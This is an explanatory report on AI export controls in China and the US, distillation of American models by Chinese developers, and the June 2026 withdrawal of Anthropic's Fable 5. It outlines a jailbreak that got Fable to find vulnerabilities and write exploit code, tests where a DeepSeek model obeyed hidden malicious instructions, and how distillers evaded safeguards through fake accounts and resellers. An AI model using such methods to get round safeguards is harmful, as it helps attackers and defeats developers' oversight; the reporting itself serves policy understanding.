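These were scholars' suggestions, but officials were already discussing limits of their own. The Ministry of Commerce began leading closed-door talks in June, with the state planning agency involved, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Reuters revealed the ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July. The talks covered open and closed models. Officials also considered limiting who could fund AI start-ups and, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. The measures might apply only to future models or never take effect, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models*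 (2026).

In a speech at the Shanghai conference the same month, Xi Jinping praised open source and called for new laws on AI risk. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) took the speech as a sign that Beijing might tighten control over the release of open models.

The October draft was milder than Chen's scheme. In it, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. One proposed ban covers AI that writes and mutates malicious code. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence. The draft's effect will depend largely on whether officials apply the licence rule to general-purpose models, since any model that is good at programming can also look for flaws.

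According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, the draft sets three thresholds for large models: training compute above 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability among the top ten in the world. Meeting any one is apparently enough. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Stan's information comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

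Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is under it at 1.6 trillion, and its main training run used about a tenth of the compute threshold (6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁵ operations). The size threshold therefore most affects very sparse models like K3, and a developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model.

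The top-ten threshold is less predictable because a model's rank depends on which test is used and what rivals release. K3 launched in third place on the Artificial Analysis index, but Huxiu reported that by December every Chinese model had dropped out of the top ten.

### How the draft treats each way of going abroad

Under the draft, what a developer may do with a restricted model depends on whether the technology itself leaves China. A ministry spokesperson explained the distinction in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A published with the proposal.

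| Way of offering a restricted model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or other online service | No export licence |
| Light version running on a user's own device | No export licence |
| Publishing the weights | Licence, close to automatic |
| Running the model in the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be close to automatic |
| Installing it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
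| Technology that is already public | Outside the rules |

These rules would make selling access to a closed model slightly easier than publishing an open one, since only publishing would need a licence. The difference is small while approval is nearly automatic. If officials became stricter, developers could still sell access to foreign customers online, but they would lose those who refuse to send data to a Chinese company. Z.ai published its models partly to reach such customers.

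A foreign bank that wanted to run a restricted closed model on its own servers would face the most difficulty. It could use the same model through an API without a Chinese licence, but many banks would probably prefer not to.

### What is already in force

The licences and bans are still proposals. Consultation has closed, but the ministries apparently had not issued a final list by early December. But China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) made registration compulsory from 16 October until the revised list takes effect. A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or passes control of it to a foreign owner. Exports that had begun but not finished must also be registered. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed.

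Exporters fill in a registration form with the recipient, destination country, purpose and expected value of the export. The form suits a contract between two companies much better than an open release, which anyone in any country can download for free.

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to the post by Yuyuan Tantian that Stan quotes. Neither company had commented at the time. The approval concerned the transfer of the technology. It did not open foreign markets to DeepSeek, whose models were already available abroad, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out.

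Chinese developers kept releasing models after the announcement. Z.ai's new model was available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro two days later. Raschka counts it among open-weight models, and it is presumably still above the 2-trillion threshold.

Beijing also now requires leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before they travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources. The travel limits protect knowledge of how to build the next model, which the weights don't contain, but they don't prevent anyone from uploading a model.

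In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities later ordered the companies to unwind the deal. By July 2026 Tencent was reportedly buying Manus for more than Meta had offered, according to Graylin and colleagues. The case was about ownership and is not a precedent for banning open weights, but it suggests that a company founded in China can't escape Beijing's control just by moving its headquarters. The new registration rule covers similar deals, in which a foreign company takes control of Chinese technology.

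### Do developers feel pressure to close their models?

Lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues in July that the government was not pressing them to close their weights. This seemed to conflict with the Reuters report published about ten days before the conference. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the labs might not yet have known about the plans, that officials might have disagreed among themselves, or that the planned limits might have been narrower than a general move to closed models.

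Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai almost certainly knew something, since Reuters reported that they had attended the meetings. The ministry's spokesperson also said that officials had consulted the main companies before releasing the October draft. Other labs may have known less. The draft best fits the idea of narrower limits, because it restricts the strongest models while making them easy to publish. The lab leaders may therefore have been telling the truth about their current models even while officials discussed limits on future ones. They also had an obvious reason to reassure foreign visitors, since much of their growth comes from those visitors' countries.

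A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that Beijing tolerates the publication of China's largest models because few people have enough compute to run them on a scale that could threaten national security. The United States does, but it already has better models. This argument would be much weaker if a Chinese model took the lead, because publishing it would give American companies something they lacked. It would also weaken if smaller models, which run on ordinary hardware, became good at cyberattacks.

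Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. Registration gives the ministry a list of who exports what, and it can later refuse licences. So far, however, the only reported decisions on open models under the new system are the two approvals.

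## How do the US and its AI companies keep American and Chinese models apart?

American AI companies refuse to serve users in China, and Anthropic also refuses Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Some Chinese developers still get access. By Anthropic's count, five of them exchanged about 190 million messages with its Claude models between March and July 2026, mostly to train their own models. American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning and check more customers' identities. The US government bars some Chinese models from its own devices, but American businesses can still use them. Competition from Chinese open-weight models helped persuade OpenAI to release an open-weight model of its own.

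### Who can buy access to American models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their AI models in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers' software from its API in July 2024, saying only that it did not support the region. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), the absence of ChatGPT spurred the growth of Chinese alternatives from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

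China's content rules would make a public launch there difficult anyway, so an American company that stays out gives up less revenue than you would expect from the size of the Chinese market.

Anthropic went further in September 2025 and banned companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in China or another unsupported region. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer lawfully buy access to Claude. The ownership test was new. OpenAI was already blocking users in China, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's ban the first time an American AI company had limited sales there.

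Anthropic's main stated reason for the ban was security. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. The company also worried that Chinese-owned customers would use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American companies. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That makes the security motive more believable, though a company might also accept such a loss to slow its rivals.

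### How distillation works

To distil a rival's stronger model (the teacher), a developer sends it a large set of questions or tasks, often in programming or mathematics, and saves the answers. The developer usually discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests, and then trains its own model (the student) on the rest.

During this training, the student learns to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the following loss:

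Loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. The loss is low when the student would probably have written the same answer.

The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to break a hard problem down, check a step and recover from a mistake. The student can learn very little from the final answer alone.

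The student can also write several answers for the teacher to grade, and training then makes the higher-graded ones more likely. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude this way.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies object when a competitor distils their models without permission. Their terms forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing model.

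### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI began raising the issue of distillation privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In February 2026 it told the House of Representatives' China committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to hide its activity (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation (Reuters, in The News). In September it made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress in April 2026 that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

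Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Among other requests, DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

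In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic said operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic's next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), put the figure for Alibaba at 151 million for May to July. Either the activity grew rapidly after the letter, or Anthropic later traced more of its earlier traffic to Alibaba.

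The September report covers a different period for each company, so the daily averages are easier to compare than the totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
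| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Not every exchange became a training example. Z.ai used most of its requests to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, which is AI research assistance rather than distillation.

Anthropic gave no totals for the other two companies in the report. It accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a reseller of American models through a shell company.

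Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude in secret and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. If this is right, some customers' good impressions of Moonshot's Kimi were based on Claude's answers. This would not affect tests of Kimi's published weights, because testers run the model independently of Moonshot's service.

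The US government has backed the companies' case. In April, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, and said Beijing tacitly encouraged but did not direct it, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

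### The replies, and what outsiders can check

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo, and TechInformed reported that none of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly by the time of publication. Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times when the newspaper covered the June accusation. In 2025, during the scientific review of its R1 paper, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models but acknowledged that its web data contained text written by AI.

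China's commerce ministry has responded more forcefully. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

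The charge of a double standard has some merit. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its own training data. But the ministry's defence of the technique does not address the allegations about fake accounts and stolen payment cards, which would be wrong whatever the accounts were used for.

Chinese developers use American models' answers in training, and outsiders can establish this. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that developers were doing so in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). This is better evidence than a competitor's accusation because much of it comes from the Chinese side.

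Outsiders can't easily check who was behind a given account. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, but most of that evidence is private. A finished model's writing doesn't help much either. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but it could have learned that from ChatGPT conversations people posted online.

It is even harder to tell how much distillation helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 755 billion tokens, or about 2 per cent of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. Distilled text therefore cannot replace pre-training, and it does not supply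 a new architecture or make a model run well on Huawei's chips.

A small amount of good data can still make a big difference in post-training. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason like R1. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. The agencies' word "core" seems too strong for Chinese AI development as a whole, but it may be fair for how some models are trained in programming and reasoning.

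ByteDance is an exception. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Neither Anthropic's September report nor the joint advisory accuses the company. A Chinese developer can evidently become one of the country's largest without distilling American models, though ByteDance has more money and users than most of its rivals.

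Anthropic also uses distillation to defend the chip controls. It argues that people who see Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed overlook how much of that progress came from American models. It also says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The first argument is plausible, but the second is less convincing, because a company needs few chips of its own to collect answers through an API, and far fewer to train on those answers than to pre-train a model. If distillation works as well as Anthropic says, it is also a way around the controls.

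Anthropic has money at stake as well as security. Osmonbekov (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that the company was asking for government help as it prepared to go public. Investors will want to know how long it can stay ahead if competitors can copy its models cheaply. Export controls did not cover distillation at the time, so Anthropic had to rely mostly on its terms of service and own defences.

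### How American products have changed

OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. This was four months before DeepSeek released R1, so American companies had a commercial motive to hide reasoning before the public dispute over Chinese distillation began. In April 2025 OpenAI also started requiring a government-issued ID from organisations before they could use some of its most advanced models.

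Anthropic links its more recent changes directly to distillation. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full version. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic added "preserved thinking", which prevents new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on. Anthropic also uses classifiers to check for signs of distillation and block suspicious requests. If an account seems to belong to a reseller or someone in an unsupported country, its owner may have to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail.

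Safeguards built for another purpose can also hinder distillation. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable, but the model's cybersecurity safeguards made the results so poor that Z.ai gave up and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's flagship, which it thought had weaker safeguards. Weak safeguards may therefore help a developer's competitors as well as hackers.

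In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the new methods had cut both the data collected by distillers and the reasoning tokens they extracted by around 90 to 99 per cent. These are Anthropic's own early figures, and they can include only the distillation it detects. They would still show a success if some developers had found a method that Anthropic had not noticed.

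These measures also cause problems for ordinary customers. EconoTimes reported that some developers had to update their software and that the classifiers could block harmless requests, though in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for customers and independent researchers to see why it gave a wrong answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their terms in November 2026. OpenAI now screens outside services that give their users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The requirement took effect on 20 November, the same day as OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), under which people who get around its safeguards may lose access. These changes put pressure on resellers, the main route by which Anthropic says Chinese developers reach its models.

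Anthropic's changes took effect on 12 November and clarified which people and businesses its regional ban covers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the wider revision as clarifying existing rules, so the revision was probably a smaller step than OpenAI's.

The timing is only weak evidence that these defences widened the test-score gap in the autumn. K3.1 Pro came out less than two weeks after Anthropic announced its results, so Moonshot may have collected much of the model's training data before the defences took full effect. Models released in the first half of 2027 will be a better test, although the remote-access rule will also affect them.

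### Chinese models in the United States

American governments moved quickly to keep DeepSeek off official devices. Within days of R1's release, the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek, and Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January 2025. The defence law Congress passed in December 2025 orders the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. A bill introduced in June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would extend such limits to federal agencies generally.

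None of these measures covers a private company's own use of Chinese models. A push for wider restrictions revived in July 2026, the month Moonshot launched K3. By early August, Chinese developers also faced the threat of US sanctions over distillation, according to Stan. No general ban on Chinese models appears to have followed by early December.

Blacklisting a developer would not necessarily stop Americans from using its models. BIS put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, but the listing restricts only exports to the company, so Americans can still download Z.ai's weights. A ban on using such weights would be hard to enforce against businesses that run them on their own servers.

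The security risks depend on how a customer uses the model. With a Chinese company's online service, the main concern is the privacy of the customer's data. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories. In its September report, Anthropic, a competitor of all three companies, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed customers' conversations into Claude, including names, email addresses and company data.

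Running the weights privately avoids that problem, but the model still has weaknesses of its own. In tests by CAISI in September 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. When testers used a common method of getting past guardrails, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These results are more than a year old and do not show that DeepSeek built in the weaknesses deliberately. Businesses can add their own filters and limit what an agent may do.

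American companies still use Chinese models. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. That year Nvidia based some of its reasoning models on Qwen and trained them on answers from DeepSeek's R1. Training on R1's answers was also distillation, but DeepSeek's licence explicitly allows it.

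Officials also worry about dependence on Chinese models. The Washington Times (2026) covered a June report warning that Chinese AI could spread around the world through open weights and aggressive pricing. For downloaded models, the risk is mostly losing access to future versions. Airbnb, for example, might build a lot of software around the current Qwen model and then be unable to get the next one if Beijing kept it in China.

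### Did Chinese open weights lead Americans to publish more?

The case is strongest for OpenAI, which had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that changing course was not its highest priority. OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model in March 2025 and released gpt-oss on 5 August. Altman then told CNBC that without such a release the world would have been built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was one factor in the decision.

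The dates fit the stated reason, and outside evidence can't show much more than that. Altman was also appealing to customers and officials who preferred an American product. OpenAI wanted a share of the market for open models, but it kept its best models closed to avoid giving away what it charges for.

Nvidia's Nemotron models are weaker evidence. The company released the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 in June 2024, seven months before R1. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, and a good free model gives more people a reason to buy them. Chinese competition may have sped up later releases, but it did not start the series. Meta and Google had also published open-weight models before R1.

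The US government adopted the same goal in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, calling for "leading open models founded on American values". It argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. OpenAI had announced gpt-oss four months earlier, so the plan did not cause that release. But it shows that the White House had come to see published weights as a way to compete with China, even though Chinese developers can use them too.

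The Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative is named after the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The initiative therefore came well after both R1 and the Action Plan. This timing is consistent with a response to China, but national laboratories have their own reason to want open models, because they can run such models on their own supercomputers and adapt them with sensitive data.

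## How does Washington control the release of American models?

No American law requires a licence to release an AI model, and President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly avoided creating such a requirement. Instead, the government has relied on export controls and private requests. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for 18 days that month, and OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. The legal case against Anthropic's models included the risk from countries such as China, but the immediate cause of the withdrawal was a report that researchers had got past a model's guardrails against hacking.

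### From Mythos to a voluntary testing order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding software flaws to distribute more widely, according to Fortune (2026). The company reported that a preview had independently found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that developers competing for investment also benefit from announcing that their models are dangerous. But Mythos Preview later beat GPT-5.5 at developing exploits in CAISI's tests, which suggests that the warning was not only marketing.

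The White House planned to respond with an executive order on 21 May. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Trump signed an order on 2 June. BGR describes it as a scaled-back version of the draft, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical.

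The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and cyber agency, would use these tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and to help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The 30 days come before those partners receive the model, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

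Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. But another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary programme, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic launched its next models a week later.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong guardrails and went to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

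Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's guardrails. With it, they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, and no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

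The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter and how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

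Anthropic later tested whether other models could do the same work. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. These tests suggest that the jailbreak gave an attacker little new capability. But Anthropic ran them to defend itself, and the government has not published its assessment.

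More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. One supporter, Luta Security, acknowledged that colleagues who backed the letter had not yet read the Amazon paper. The letter is therefore better evidence that defenders found the models useful than that the jailbreak was harmless.

### How Fable came back

Mythos, the model with fewer guardrails, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos, while Fable stayed offline. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who used the models, since they could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

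Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main change, which was a new version of the company's safety classifier. The classifier is a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests and answers, and the new version blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

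The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to stop many requests that were probably safe, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It considered Amazon's jailbreak a minor breach of this margin. On that view, customers lost some useful help so that Anthropic could close a gap that posed little danger. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extremely strong.

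This is a clear case of government action changing how an American model behaves. The change came soon after the letter, Anthropic says it worked with the government on the change, and the classifier targets the behaviour that prompted the letter.

Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its strongest models and their guardrails, share information about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and compute for joint research with the government. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the proposed scale, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Officials and companies had no agreed scale in June, which helps explain why they reached opposite conclusions from the same report.

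Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that, under the settlement, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria and offered no hearing or appeal. The executive order had not required approval for the model, but Lutnick said in a public post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

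### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

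In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said such limits should not become the long-term default because they kept the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and people defending computer systems. It accepted them temporarily as the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

OpenAI had also found that Sol, the strongest version, did not cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking set by the company's safety rules. In those tests, Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still thought a phased release was sensible because such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model. But it would have launched more widely without the government's request. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned open access.

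On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began. The Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI agreed to the limits knowing what had happened to Anthropic. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, and OpenAI had another reason to cooperate, because it wanted to influence the framework officials were writing.

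Officials used the Anthropic case as a warning to other companies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. He was answering a question about whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward (S&P Global, 2026). The programme is formally voluntary, but this threat puts pressure on companies to take part.

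The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Developers that deal with the government may know what it contains, but their customers, smaller competitors and foreign governments have to infer the rules from individual cases.

### How one letter could impose a licence

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, and BIS does not have to publish the letter or ask for public comment first. The agency has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the letters often precede public rules. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person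 in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and that is-informed letters did not require such review. That may be true of the military-intelligence ground. But two Democrats and two Republicans had asked how Commerce could skip a separate requirement. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they wrote that the Act calls for an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies an emerging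 technology for control.

### Is using a model online an export?

A customer in Toronto who uses Fable gets answers over the internet but never receives the model itself. Commerce had to treat this online use as an export before it could require a licence.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates the things that the government might be trying to control.

| What the government treats as the export | Who loses access | How well export law fits |
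|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly foreign employees of the developer | Best, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Answers that help make or use controlled items, such as hacking tools | Foreign users who could get such answers | Arguable, because the law covers information needed to develop or use them |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Worst, because the user never receives the model |

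The letter seems to have relied on the broadest reading. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick named the two models rather than particular kinds of answers, and did not identify any controlled items that the models' answers could help someone make.

This reading departs from the 2009 and 2014 BIS opinions that had kept rented compute outside export controls, and from a 2011 opinion. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the three opinions left remote use of cloud software uncontrolled as long as the provider did not transfer technology or source code, and they were still on the agency's website in June. The House bill on remote access, passed in January, would also have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control such access.

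Commerce's best counterargument may be distillation. If a Chinese developer can use a model's answers to train a similar one, online access does pass on some of the technology. But ordinary software carries a comparable risk, because an expert can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code. Even so, the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States cover source code but not finished programs. *Harvard Law Review* argues that there is no good reason to treat a model's answers more strictly.

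The government had few better options. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, covered some models' weights but not use of those models online. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but the law behind them exempts "informational materials", which could include a model's answers.

No court has ruled on whether the order exceeded the export-control statute. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that it did and asking the court to cancel the order. The company dropped the case after Fable returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore use the same argument again. BIS took a safer approach in its November rule on rented compute, regulating the export of the chips instead.

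### Was competition with China the cause?

The letter is weak evidence of motive. The regulation that Lutnick cited applies only to military-intelligence risks involving certain countries, so he had to invoke such a risk whatever his main concern was. Other facts count against the idea that the order was mainly about China. Anthropic already refused to serve users in China and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so the order mostly affected customers in friendly countries. If Anthropic's tests are right, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration in the Amazon report.

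A worldwide ban could still make sense as a measure against China. Chinese developers have allegedly reached Claude through resellers and thousands of fake accounts, so Chinese intelligence services could presumably do the same. Blocking only users who appear to be in China would not stop them. But that does not explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whatever their nationality. Rozenshtein warned that the order could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

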